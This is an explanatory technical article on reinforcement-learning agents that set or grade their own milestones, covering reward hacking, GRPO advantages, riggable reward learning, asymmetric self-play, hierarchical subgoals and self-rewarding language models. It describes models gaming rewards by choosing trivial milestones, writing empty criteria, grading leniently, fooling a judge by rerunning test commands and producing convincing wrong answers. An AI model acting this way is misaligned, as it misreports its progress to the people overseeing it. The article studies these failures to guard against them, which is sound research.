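# Agents that set their own milestones and are rewarded for reaching them

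## Why an agent that sets its own milestones has a conflict of interest

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts on an environment and observes what happens, and a reward function assigns the result a number. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the agent's goal as finding the policy, or rule for choosing its next action, that has the largest expected sum of rewards. In a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself. Its actions are pieces of text, many of them commands to a tool such as a code editor or web browser, and its observations are what the tool returns. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. Training means sampling many rollouts, scoring them, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

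Long tasks make this difficult because the score usually comes only at the end. An agent may take fifty steps to fix a bug and then receive a single score of 1 or 0. One remedy is to also reward the agent for reaching milestones, which are intermediate results on the way to the larger task. Some methods let the model being trained choose its own milestones, write the criteria for reaching them, or judge whether it reached them. The model can then raise its reward without getting better at the task, for instance by choosing milestones it is almost certain to reach.

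### What milestones are for

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured how often a single final reward ignores partial progress. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating or cleaning an object. Between 39 and 47 per cent of rollouts reached at least one milestone but failed the task, and these received the same reward as rollouts that achieved nothing. Fewer than 27 per cent succeeded. With only a final reward, a correct early action also loses credit whenever a later action makes the attempt fail. At the worst point of training, over 40 per cent of the actions that recurred in identical states were credited in one rollout and penalised in another.

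BEACON adds a detector for visible changes in the environment, such as the agent having picked up the object or finished heating it. Each action on the way to a completed milestone earns a share of the milestone's reward, and the share shrinks by 5 per cent for every step between the action and the milestone. On the longest chores, success rose from 53.5 per cent with the final reward alone to 92.9 per cent with BEACON.

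So milestones can help a great deal. But BEACON fixes its milestone detector before training, and the detector reads the simulator's state, so the policy cannot redefine the milestones. Many tasks have no such detector, and the easy alternative is to let the model supply the milestones.

### Three roles and three routes to unearned reward

In any scheme of this kind, a proposer sets the task or milestone, a solver tries to reach it, and a verifier decides whether the solver did. In BEACON, the researchers are the proposer, the policy is the solver, and the simulator's state is the verifier. The simulator's state provides an outside check, meaning a test whose result the model in training cannot change. Other outside checks include running a program and comparing an answer with a reference solution.

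The conflict of interest arises when the same policy that solves the task also proposes the milestones or verifies that they were reached. Training makes a policy more likely to repeat whatever earned more reward, so if naming easy milestones earned more reward, the policy becomes more likely to name them. This can happen without any scheming by the model.

This is a special case of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as training that shifts a model towards outputs with a high measured reward but a lower value on the real objective. Usually the measure is fixed and the policy has to find by chance where it differs from the real objective, but a policy that writes part of the measure can increase the difference itself.

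An agent that sets its own milestones can make its reward easier to get in three ways. It can choose an easier milestone. It can keep the milestone's name but weaken the criteria, so that any test satisfies "write a test that reproduces the bug". Or it can keep the criteria but grade leniently, accepting a test that doesn't reproduce the bug.

Emptier criteria and lenient grading need different fixes, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows. A rubric is a written list of success criteria. In one part of that work, the verifier used in training graded leniently, giving credit for criteria that stronger judges rejected. A stronger verifier reduced this problem. The trained model still beat its untrained version when judges applied the rubric, but lost to it when the same class of judges compared the answers without one. The rubric had left out qualities such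 as factual precision and conciseness, and more careful grading cannot make up for missing criteria.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harm a missing criterion can do. A model of 4 billion parameters had to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request, and the researchers could compute exactly which features of the request had decided the outcome. With a reward that checked both that the model cited the deciding features and that it cited no others, its score on unseen programs rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. The researchers then trained it with a reward that checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. The model learned to cite unnecessary features, and one explanation listed eight when only three had decided the outcome. Its score on the weaker check was 0.940, while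 its true score fell to 0.667. The harm recurred in all ten replication runs and exceeded two standard errors in seven of them, but its size varied too much to generalise from. The model did not write its own criterion, so the result measures only the effect of a weaker criterion once it is in place.

Lenient grading is a particular danger when the verifier is a language model acting as a judge. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that asks for repeated attempts to fix and retry. An agent can mislead the judge by running the same test command several times. To counter this, the paper uses programmed checks for repeated or empty commands, which can only subtract reward.

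In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an agent rate its own progress before each action as positive, neutral or negative, and converted the rating into a reward of +0.1, 0 or −0.1. They tested this with a model of 1.7 billion parameters on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Agents that used the ratings only as guidance succeeded 49.2 per cent of the time. When the ratings also counted as reward from the start of training, success fell to 39.7 per cent. When the reward was introduced at step 40 and later phased out, success was 56.3 per cent.

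The researchers attribute the drop to immature ratings, but inflated ratings would also cause it. An episode runs to at most 15 steps, so an agent that rates every step positive can collect 1.5 in reward, compared with the usual 1 for completing the task. The success rates alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### A bug fix with three milestones

The choice of milestone is the easiest route to show with numbers. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug and may name one milestone. It earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the milestone and 0 if it does not. It has three options, with made-up but plausible chances of success.

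| Milestone | Chance of success | Average reward if the agent picks it | Variance of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the file | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Write a test that reproduces the bug | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Pass hidden tests | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Hidden tests are tests the agent cannot see, and passing them is the best evidence in this example that the bug is fixed. But the agent earns the most reward by choosing "open the file" as its milestone every time. It does not need to lie to do this, because it reaches each milestone it names and an honest verifier confirms that it did.

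The obvious fix is to give larger rewards for harder milestones. Rewards of 1, 2 and 10 would make the three options equal on average. But the agent's chance of success varies from bug to bug. On a harder bug, where it passes the hidden tests one time in fifty, a reward of 10 is worth only 0.2 on average, so opening the file is again the best option. A list of rewards also covers only the milestones on it, and a language model can set any milestone it can put into words.

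### Group-relative advantages

Many language-model agents train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a recent method for long agent tasks, still uses. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same task and compares each rollout's reward with the rest of its group. The advantage of rollout *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

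where *r* stands for the rewards in the group and std for their standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the text of that rollout more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. An absolute reward of 1 therefore means nothing by itself. What counts is whether the other rollouts got less.

Suppose first that somebody else assigns the milestone, and that it is to open the file. Every rollout opens it and earns 1, so the mean is 1, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing. Arunkumar and colleagues saw this happen with a reward that checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. Nearly every rollout did, and 137 of 150 training steps carried no signal. This is common in ordinary training too. *EP-GRPO* (2026) analyses a GRPO run on mathematics problems in which 58.77 per cent of steps had groups with identical rewards, and the share grew as training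 went on. *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that variants of GRPO that change the baseline or drop the division by the standard deviation do not help, because equal rewards leave nothing to compare.

According to the analysis in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), the signal is strongest when rewards vary most, which for a reward of 1 or 0 happens at a success rate of one half. The last column of the table shows this. On assigned milestones, GRPO therefore learns most from the reproducing test and nothing from opening the file. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this a natural curriculum because training concentrates on tasks at the edge of the model's ability.

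GRPO protects against trivial milestones only while every rollout in a group has the same milestone. If each rollout names its own, that choice becomes part of the behaviour that GRPO compares, and the protection is lost.

In a group of four rollouts, two choose to open the file and earn 1 each, and two choose to write the reproducing test and earn 1 and 0. The mean reward is 0.75. Before dividing by the standard deviation, each easy pick has an advantage of +0.25. The hard pick that succeeded also gets +0.25, although it did more work, and the one that failed gets −0.75, so hard picks average −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, changes the averages to +0.58 for easy picks and −0.58 for hard ones, so training makes the easy choice more common either way.

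The same calculation works for any mix of easy and hard picks. Suppose a share *q* of the rollouts picks the easy milestone, and its success rate is higher than the hard one's by *d*. Before the division, the average advantage is +(1 − *q*)*d* for easy picks and −*qd* for hard picks. With *d* at 0.5 and nine rollouts in ten already choosing the easy milestone, a hard pick averages −0.45. The average penalty for a hard pick grows as hard picks become rarer. Once every rollout opens the file, the training log shows a perfect score, but all the advantages are zero, so the reward no longer pushes the agent in any direction, including back toward the hard milestone.

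### Riggable reward learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) describe this kind of problem in general terms, using an agent that learns its reward function while acting to maximise it. A complete history *h* is everything the agent did and observed in an episode. A reward-function learning process ρ takes a complete history and returns a probability for each candidate reward function *R*.

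The learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone settles the reward function and the history merely supplies evidence about it. Formally, there must be a distribution η over reward functions that depends only on the environment μ, such that for every *R* and every complete history *h*

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

where ξ is the prior belief about which environment the agent is in.

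The second definition uses the average reward function that a history leads to, $e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\,R$. The process is *unriggable* if, from any point in an episode, the expected value of $e_\rho$ at the end is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Otherwise it is *riggable*, meaning the agent can change the reward function it should expect at the end by acting differently. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds only in expectation, and only if the set of possible environments is rich enough.

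The running example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The answer fixes the child's reward function, and the banker's function gives a reward of 10 where the doctor's gives 1. If both parents would give the same answer, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother will certainly say banker and the father will certainly say doctor, the child can choose the reward function by choosing which parent to ask.

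A self-chosen milestone has the same structure as the second family. Naming a milestone is one of the agent's actions, so it is part of the history, and it determines which reward function applies. A policy that always names "open the file" therefore gets a different reward function from one that always names "pass hidden tests". The expected reward function depends on the policy, which is what riggable means, and the agent gains by choosing the milestone that yields 1.0 over the one that yields 0.1.

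Armstrong and colleagues also show that an agent will accept a penalty to choose which parent it asks. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under either reward function, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1, even though asking her is now the worse action whichever career is right. In another experiment, on a small grid, both parents would have answered doctor. The agent learned to avoid them both and went straight for the banker's money. This was worth 4.9 under its own uncertain reward function and −0.1 under the correct one. A coding agent could do something similar by never running the test that would commit it to a harder milestone.

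In another of their examples, an agent is told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago. This process is uninfluenceable. If the instruction is instead to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope an hour from now, the agent "can simply write its own reward".

### Fixing the criteria beforehand, and milestones that are too hard

One safeguard is to write the success criteria before the attempt and freeze them, as in SERA, where a parent agent writes the criteria for its subtasks. This prevents anyone from fitting the criteria to the result, but a policy that is trained on rewards for meeting its own criteria can still learn to write easy ones.

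A stronger safeguard is to have something other than the policy write the criteria. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses a language model to turn each instruction into a checklist before training starts, and the checklist then stays fixed, so the policy cannot choose an easy one. But the policy can still learn to satisfy a bad checklist. In the experiments of *Rubric Dropout* (2026), an independent measure of quality rose and then declined during training, while the score on the fixed rubric kept improving.

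Another approach is to stop rewarding agents for choosing easy milestones. Absolute Zero, R-Zero and CompassPlay, in which a model writes the tasks it trains on, base the proposer's reward on how often the solver succeeds. Rewarding difficulty too strongly encourages impossible milestones. Under GRPO, every rollout on an impossible milestone earns 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns no more than it would from a trivial one. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every rollout failed and the model's relative performance. Some of this correlation is bound to reflect reverse causation, since weaker models fail more problems.

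A milestone can also have the right difficulty but be useless. Guessing whether a file has an odd number of characters succeeds about half the time, which gives the greatest possible variance, but it doesn't help fix the bug. The solver's results on a milestone show how difficult it is, but its usefulness depends on what happens afterwards. *MileGPO* (Qian, Wu et al., 2026) therefore looks for candidate milestones in successful rollouts and gives more weight to those that the final outcomes support.

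An agent can also set its own subgoals without being rewarded for reaching them. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a game-playing policy that can call itself with any goal it has already learned to achieve with some success. The policy is rewarded only for achieving the goal it received at the start of the episode. It therefore benefits from choosing an easy subgoal only if that helps with the assigned goal, but it again receives only a single reward at the end.

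## Asymmetric self-play and subgoal testing: goal setters in simulated control tasks

Agents that set goals predate language-model agents. In 2017, two research groups working with simulated mazes and robots built systems in which one policy sets goals for another. In asymmetric self-play, the goal setter receives reward when the other policy has difficulty reaching the goal. In Hierarchical Actor-Critic, it receives reward when the agent completes the whole task. In both systems, the simulator's state determines whether the other policy reached the goal, within a tolerance that the researchers fixed. The goal setter therefore cannot weaken the criteria or grade leniently, and its only possible mistake is choosing a bad goal.

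### Alice and Bob

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, gave one simulated body two policies, called Alice and Bob, with separate parameters. Alice sets a goal by acting. Starting from a state $s_0$, Alice moves around, perhaps opens a door or switches on a light, and then takes a "stop" action in some state $s_t$. In the repeat version of the game, the environment resets to $s_0$ and Bob has to reach $s_t$. In the reverse version, Bob starts from $s_t$ and has to return to $s_0$. The rewards are

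$$R_B = -\gamma\, t_B \qquad\qquad R_A = \gamma \max(0,\; t_B - t_A)$$

where $t_A$ is the number of steps Alice took, $t_B$ is the number Bob took, and γ is a scaling constant. The two share a budget of $t_{\mathrm{Max}}$ steps. If Bob fails, $t_B$ counts as everything Alice left over, $t_{\mathrm{Max}} - t_A$.

One experiment used a maze with a budget of 80 steps and γ = 0.1. Some possible episodes with those settings would have the following results.

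| Alice's steps | Bob's attempt | $t_B$ | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (stops at once) | Nothing to do | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Succeeds in 10 steps | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| 10 | Succeeds in 25 steps | 25 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| 10 | Fails | 70 | 6 | −7 |
| 30 | Fails | 50 | 2 | −5 |
| 40 | Fails | 40 | 0 | −4 |

Alice gets no reward for a goal that is trivial for Bob, because Bob then needs no more steps than Alice did. Alice also gets little or no reward for very long goals. When Bob fails, Alice's reward is γ($t_{\mathrm{Max}}$ − 2$t_A$) or zero, whichever is larger, so each extra step Alice takes lowers the reward by 2γ until it reaches zero. Sukhbaatar and colleagues conclude that Alice does best by finding the simplest task that Bob cannot yet complete.

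Alice has to reach each goal before Bob attempts it, which counters the incentive to set impossible goals that a reward for Bob's failure would normally create. In the repeat version, Bob controls the same body from the same starting state, so Alice's trajectory proves that a solution exists. Because Alice acts out the goal, she doesn't have to describe it, and Bob receives the target state as an input.

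In the reverse version the proof is weaker, because getting from $s_0$ to $s_t$ does not show that there is a way back. The way back can also be too easy. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up momentum to climb out of a valley, coasting back down to the start is far easier than climbing up, so the researchers used only the repeat version there.

The paper also argues that, in a simple enough world, Bob knows the shortest route between any two states once neither he nor Alice can gain by changing policy alone. The argument assumes finitely many states, actions whose outcomes are certain, starting states that cover the whole world, and policies stored as lookup tables. For the reverse game, it also assumes that every move can be undone equally fast. When neither player can gain by changing alone, Alice must earn zero, since a positive reward would mean that Bob is slower than Alice on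 some goal and could gain by taking a faster route. If Bob were slow on a goal that Alice sets, he could improve, and if he were slow on a goal that she never sets, she could profit by setting it. The goal setter therefore earns nothing once training has fully succeeded, whereas in the bug-fixing example with three milestones, an agent that only ever opened files got a perfect score.

### What Alice taught Bob

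Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested the method by mixing self-play with episodes of the target task Bob had to learn. They ran each experiment ten times. In a hallway of 25 positions, an Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first but later held Bob back, because it never set long journeys. A trained Alice set longer journeys as Bob improved, and Bob did about as well as an agent that received a bonus for visiting rarely seen states.

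The maze contained a light switch, a key switch and a door. In the training run that the paper examines closely, Alice's goals became more complex instead of drifting towards trivial milestones. Alice at first touched nothing, then set goals involving one object, then two, then three. An Alice that acted at random never used more than one object.

Self-play also helped in harder environments. In SwimmerGather, a jointed worm must swim towards apples and avoid bombs. A basic policy-gradient method failed completely on its own but learned the task with self-play. In a StarCraft task, where the agent had to gather minerals and build a barracks before it could train marines, self-play outperformed the bonus for rare states. These comparisons include only the steps spent on the target task. In one version of the swimming experiment, self-play made up 75 per cent of all steps, so the saving in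 total experience is smaller than it appears from the learning curves.

The maze also showed that goals can be hard enough yet fail to train the skill the target task needs. In the target task the light is always off at the start, so Bob has to learn to switch it on. When the light was off at the start of only 30 per cent of self-play episodes, the reverse version worked well because Bob often had to turn the light back on after Alice had turned it off. The repeat version did poorly because Bob seldom started in the dark. Alice's reward was the same in both versions and did not depend on the target task.

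Another weakness is that Alice has no reason to set varied goals. Its reward is an average over episodes, so it does best by repeatedly setting the single hardest goal it can find. In the swimming task, Alice mostly taught Bob to move in one direction. The equilibrium argument doesn't rule this out in practice, because neural networks learn by small adjustments and Alice may never try the goals Bob hasn't learned to reach.

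Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) found a more serious failure when they compared the method with their own in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*. A point had to reach the end of a G-shaped maze, and Alice proposed Bob's starting positions. The method performed very poorly because Alice often got stuck proposing poor starting positions. They attribute this partly to Alice's continuous actions, which were drawn from a distribution with a single peak and so could not favor several distinct actions at once. The reward formula may add to the problem. If Bob is already faster than Alice everywhere Alice knows how to go, all of Alice's rewards are zero and provide no information about where to look next.

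Alice demonstrates each goal before setting it, which guarantees that the goal is possible but also limits Alice to goals it has learned to reach. *It Takes Four to Tango* (2022), which studies several ways of generating goals through self-play, notes that this limit can waste many early episodes on simple and redundant goals.

### The 2021 version: a robot arm

Sukhbaatar and colleagues used self-play to supplement training on a target task. *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) trained Bob on Alice's goals alone. Alice and Bob controlled identical simulated robot arms, and a goal was an arrangement of objects on a table. Alice no longer chose when to stop. It acted for a fixed number of steps, 100 when the objects were blocks, and the objects' final arrangement became the goal.

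The new reward ignored time and depended on Bob's success or failure.

| Alice's goal | Alice's reward if Bob succeeds | Alice's reward if Bob fails |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1 | 6 |
| Valid, but with an object outside the permitted area | −2 | 3 |
| Invalid | 0 (Bob gets no turn) | 0 (Bob gets no turn) |

A goal is invalid if no object has moved or if one has fallen off the table. The movement rule blocks the most trivial goal, in which nothing moves and Bob succeeds without acting. An object has to move by more than the tolerance for success, which is 4 centimetres in position and 0.2 radians in rotation. The penalty of 3 discourages goals that the robot's camera can't see properly. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024) describes such penalties as hand-crafted assumptions about what kinds of goals Alice should set. So people still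 influenced the goals, even though Alice proposed all of them.

Plappert and colleagues also tried the older time-based reward in their system and got very similar performance. That is plausible because Alice's fixed number of steps already limits how hard a goal can be.

The new game has a loophole. Alice sets up to five goals per episode, and once Bob fails at one, the rest count as failures without an attempt. Alice can then earn 6 for any valid goal, including one that Bob could easily reach. This doesn't seem to have made her goals trivial. When the researchers matched policies from different stages of training on tasks with two blocks, Bob succeeded less often on goals set by later versions of Alice, and later versions of Bob did better against the same Alice. In 20 per cent of training games, each policy played a past version of its opponent, which helped prevent forgetting.

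Whenever Bob failed, the researchers also trained him to imitate the actions Alice had taken to reach the goal, a technique called behavioural cloning. They left out goals that Bob had solved, because Alice may have reached them by accident and by a clumsy route. When they removed imitation, Bob failed every test task. In this setting, Bob therefore needed demonstrations of how to reach goals as well as proof that they were reachable.

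Bob was tested on pushing, flipping, picking up and stacking blocks, and could do all four without having trained on them. Policies trained directly on a mixture of these tasks made no progress without a curriculum, and even with all of the team's hand-designed curricula they never learned to pick up or stack blocks. A larger version trained with up to ten varied objects and handled many new tasks, such as setting a table, but still struggled with rolling balls and with stacks of more than three blocks. People designed these tests separately from the game, so the results are good evidence that Alice's goals taught Bob something useful.

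### An upper level that earns reward for the final goal

Alice and Bob are opponents in asymmetric self-play, whereas the goal setter and solver in hierarchical reinforcement learning work on the same task. An upper level sets a subgoal, and a lower level takes the actions needed to reach it. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method of this kind called Hierarchical Actor-Critic. The upper level sees the current state and the final goal, and chooses a state as the subgoal. The lower level has at most *H* steps to reach it before the upper level chooses another. The method can also use three or more levels.

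The lower level receives −1 for each step that doesn't reach its subgoal and 0 for the step that does. The upper level receives −1 for each subgoal that doesn't get the agent to the final goal and 0 for the one that does. The upper level receives no extra reward when the lower level reaches a subgoal.

Suppose a robot is 20 steps from a flag and *H* is 5. If the upper level names four subgoals that are five steps apart, it receives −1 three times and then 0, for a total of −3. If it names 20 subgoals that are one step apart, it receives −19, so easy subgoals are a bad choice. If the upper level earned 1 for every subgoal reached, the one-step subgoals would be worth 20 and the five-step subgoals only 4. It could earn even more by repeatedly naming the state the robot was already in.

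The reward that Levy and colleagues use encourages the upper level to set subgoals that are too far away. The upper level would get the best possible total, 0, if it chose the flag as its first subgoal and the lower level reached it. But the lower level can't reach the flag, which is 20 steps away, in the 5 steps it has.

### Hindsight and subgoal testing

Both levels learn at the same time. Early in training, the lower level misses most of its subgoals, including sensible ones, so the upper level can't tell a bad subgoal from a good one that the lower level hasn't yet learned to reach.

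Levy and colleagues deal with this by rewriting the record. Suppose the robot is in state $s_0$, the upper level names subgoal $g_0$, and after five steps the robot has only reached $s_1$. The algorithm records that the upper level named $s_1$ and that the robot reached it, with a reward of −1 because $s_1$ is not the flag. They call this record a hindsight action transition. From it, the upper level learns what would have happened if it had named $s_1$ and the lower level had been perfect. The algorithm also stores copies of the records with the final goal replaced by a state the robot reached, so that each level has some examples of success.

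The upper level's reward depends only on whether the robot has reached the final goal, so changing a subgoal to match the result does not inflate the reward. The change would be cheating if the upper level were rewarded for reaching subgoals.

After this rewriting, every subgoal in the records is one that the robot reached within *H* steps, so the upper level gets no data on what happens when it chooses a distant one. It chooses subgoals using a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow from each, and the network may give high estimates to distant subgoals because no record contradicts them. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and Saenko, 2018) describes how the upper level can then choose the same unrealistic subgoal repeatedly, because the failures never change the network's estimate.

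Subgoal testing fills the gap by checking, about 30 per cent of the time, whether the lower level can reach the subgoal that the upper level has named. During a test, the lower level must follow its current policy exactly, without the random variation it normally adds to explore. If it has not reached the subgoal after *H* steps, the algorithm adds a record with the original subgoal and a reward of −*H*, which is −5 in the robot example. The record also excludes everything that happens afterwards from the subgoal's value, so that value is −5. This is the lowest value possible, because the network can only produce estimates between −*H* and 0. In the experiments, *H* was 10 for agents with three levels and generally between 20 and 30 for agents with two.

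The effect depends on the subgoal:

- If even a perfect lower level could not reach it in *H* steps, the only records of it are penalties, and its estimate falls towards −*H*.
- If the current lower level can reach it, testing changes little.
- If the lower level could learn to reach it but can't yet, the network receives both hindsight records and penalties, and its estimate settles between them. Hindsight records are far more common. With nine records pointing to a value of −3 and one penalty of −5, for example, the average is −3.2.

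So the upper level learns to favor subgoals that the lower level can reach now, without ruling out those it may reach later. Levy, Platt and Saenko acknowledge that the mixed records give conflicting signals, but expect the conflict to fade as the lower level improves.

In every task Levy and colleagues tried, agents with three levels outperformed agents with two, which outperformed agents with one. The tasks ranged from navigating grid worlds to moving a simulated four-legged robot across several rooms. The method did less well when a single policy had to cover varied goals. In a comparison in *MGHRL* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2019), a version trained jointly across many goal positions succeeded on 41 per cent of pushing tasks, 23 per cent of sliding tasks and 13 per cent of pick-and-place tasks.

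### The direction of drift

Levy and colleagues also trained three-level agents with different rules for missed subgoals. Without subgoal testing, the upper levels always learned to set subgoals that were out of reach, and the network assigned these high values. In another variant, the upper level received a penalty for every miss, even when the lower level was exploring at random. Both variants performed much worse. The researchers think the penalty probably gave the upper levels an incentive to set subgoals that were too close, because random exploration is less likely to cause a miss when the subgoal is near.

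The two cases differed only in the penalty for a miss. This suggests that the direction of drift depends on what the goal setter is rewarded for. When it is rewarded for goals reached, or penalised for every goal missed, it favours easy goals. When it is rewarded only for the final result, it gains nothing by choosing easy subgoals but may choose impossible ones. When it is rewarded for the solver's failure, as Alice is, it favours hard goals, and something else must keep them possible.

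A more recent method, *Strict Subgoal Execution* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), shows the same trade-off. Hwang and colleagues argue that rewriting missed subgoals leads the upper level to keep choosing ineffective ones. In their method, the upper level keeps the task reward only if the lower level reaches its assigned subgoal. A missed subgoal gets a value of zero and ends the episode in the training record, although the algorithm separately credits the last waypoint the agent reached. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the upper level too cautious, so they add a separate exploration policy that chooses with equal probability among the final goal, the subgoal with the highest estimated value and a rarely visited region.

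### Resets and goals expressed as states

Asymmetric self-play needs an environment that can be reset, or one in which Bob can undo what Alice did. Simulators allow this, but physical robots usually don't, so Plappert and colleagues proposed training in simulation and then adapting Bob to real hardware. The requirement also limits coding agents, which can often restore their files from a copy but can't undo actions such as sending an email.

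Both designs also need goals that are states of the environment, so that the simulator can check whether a block is within 4 centimetres of its target. Hierarchical Actor-Critic needs such goals both to check whether the lower level reached a subgoal and to identify the state it reached instead if it missed. The researchers still had to set the tolerances by hand.

Language agents can also reach a goal before setting it, as the proposer does with each checkpoint in Explorer-Zero. But many different sets of files could satisfy a milestone such as "write a test that reproduces the bug", and there is no distance to the goal that can be measured. Something has to turn the milestone's description into a check, and if the policy being trained does that, it can again write empty criteria or grade leniently.

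## Self-rewarding language models: one model answers and grades

In asymmetric self-play and Hierarchical Actor-Critic, the simulator's state determines whether an agent reached its goal. A simulator can't be used to check whether a written answer is helpful, so developers usually train a separate reward model on human preferences and use it as the verifier. In 2024, researchers at Meta and New York University tried letting the policy grade its own answers instead. The policy doesn't choose its tasks or write the grading criteria, so it can't make either easier. But it can still earn undeserved reward by grading leniently or by learning to write wrong answers that it accepts when it grades them.

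### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with Llama 2 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of grading. A model had written the example grades, and the researchers kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as human raters. After this preparation, each round of training has four steps:

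1. A separate model, which never changes, writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, and the researchers average the grades. The grading instructions cover relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest grades form a preference pair. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that learns from such pairs, then makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other.

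The updated model both answers and grades in the next round, so its grading changes too. Yuan and colleagues hoped that its grading would improve along with its answers, and they report that it did.

Yuan and colleagues tested the model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.94 per cent of comparisons before the first round of self-grading and 20.44 per cent after the second. It didn't improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. They conclude that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better.

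### A judge for the judge

The loop trains the model to write answers that it grades highly, but doesn't directly train it to grade well. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds that training by also using the model as a meta-judge, which evaluates its judgments. The model writes seven answers to a prompt and grades each one eleven times. For the answer whose grades vary most, the meta-judge compares judgments two at a time and picks the more accurate of each pair. The best and worst judgments then form a preference pair for training the model as a judge.

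Four rounds of this training raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent. The same procedure without the meta-judge reached 35.5 per cent. Only the first two rounds trained the model's judging, and the last two trained only its answers.

The judge gave higher grades to longer answers, so the original way of choosing pairs made answers longer in every round. To counter this, the researchers preferred the shortest answer among those with grades near the top and rejected the longest among those near the bottom. The meta-judge, which was the same model, had the same bias and preferred longer judgments. Because the researchers already knew about this bias, they could correct it with another rule, which discarded pairs in which the winning judgment was too long.

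The win rates have a similar weakness because they depend on GPT-4's judgments. If GPT-4 shares a bias with the model's own judge, answers that exploit the bias will look like progress. Tasks with known answers can help distinguish real improvement from exploiting the bias.

### The hidden-anchor audit

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) ran a self-rewarding loop with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The model wrote four answers to each training problem and graded them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Most experiments used two rounds and three random seeds.

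Zhou measured real progress with a "hidden anchor", which compares each final answer with the dataset's reference answer. The reference answers never appeared in prompts or affected training. On 1,319 test problems, the 4-billion-parameter model's judge accepted 71.6 per cent of answers before training and 93.8 per cent afterwards, while accuracy went from 20.9 to 20.2 per cent. After training, the judge overstated accuracy by about 73.5 percentage points. In a longer run of five rounds, scored on a subset of 128 problems, the judge's pass rate stayed near 90 per cent and accuracy remained flat.

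A judge that becomes more lenient during training could produce the same numbers, so Zhou also froze the original judge and had it grade answers from before and after training. On the 128-problem subset, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65 to 89 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 44 to 93 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter one. The number of wrong answers barely changed. Since the judge was the same both times, the answers must have become more convincing. They had also become shorter on average, so the length bias does not explain the rise.

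A control experiment kept the data and algorithm but rewarded exact matches with the reference answer. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 1 point. With the judge's reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points in this comparison while accuracy stayed flat, so DPO itself didn't cause the inflation.

### How large the gap can become

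Let *a* be the policy's accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *m* the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate *p* combines the correct answers it accepts with the wrong ones it accepts:

$$p = a(1-m) + (1-a)f$$

Subtracting the accuracy from both sides gives the gap:

$$p - a = (1-a)f - am \;\le\; 1-a$$

The inequality holds because *f* is at most 1 and *m* is at least 0. It means a judge can't overstate accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers.

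This is true of any grader, since a pass rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so it doesn't show how bad a particular judge is. In the experiment, training brought the gap close to the limit. Starting accuracy was 20.9 per cent, so the limit was 79.1 points, and the gap reached 73.5. When the policies could reason step by step before answering, they started with accuracies of 76 to 88 per cent, and the gap was 8.6 to 12.5 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions where the model was 89 per cent accurate, the judge slightly understated accuracy.

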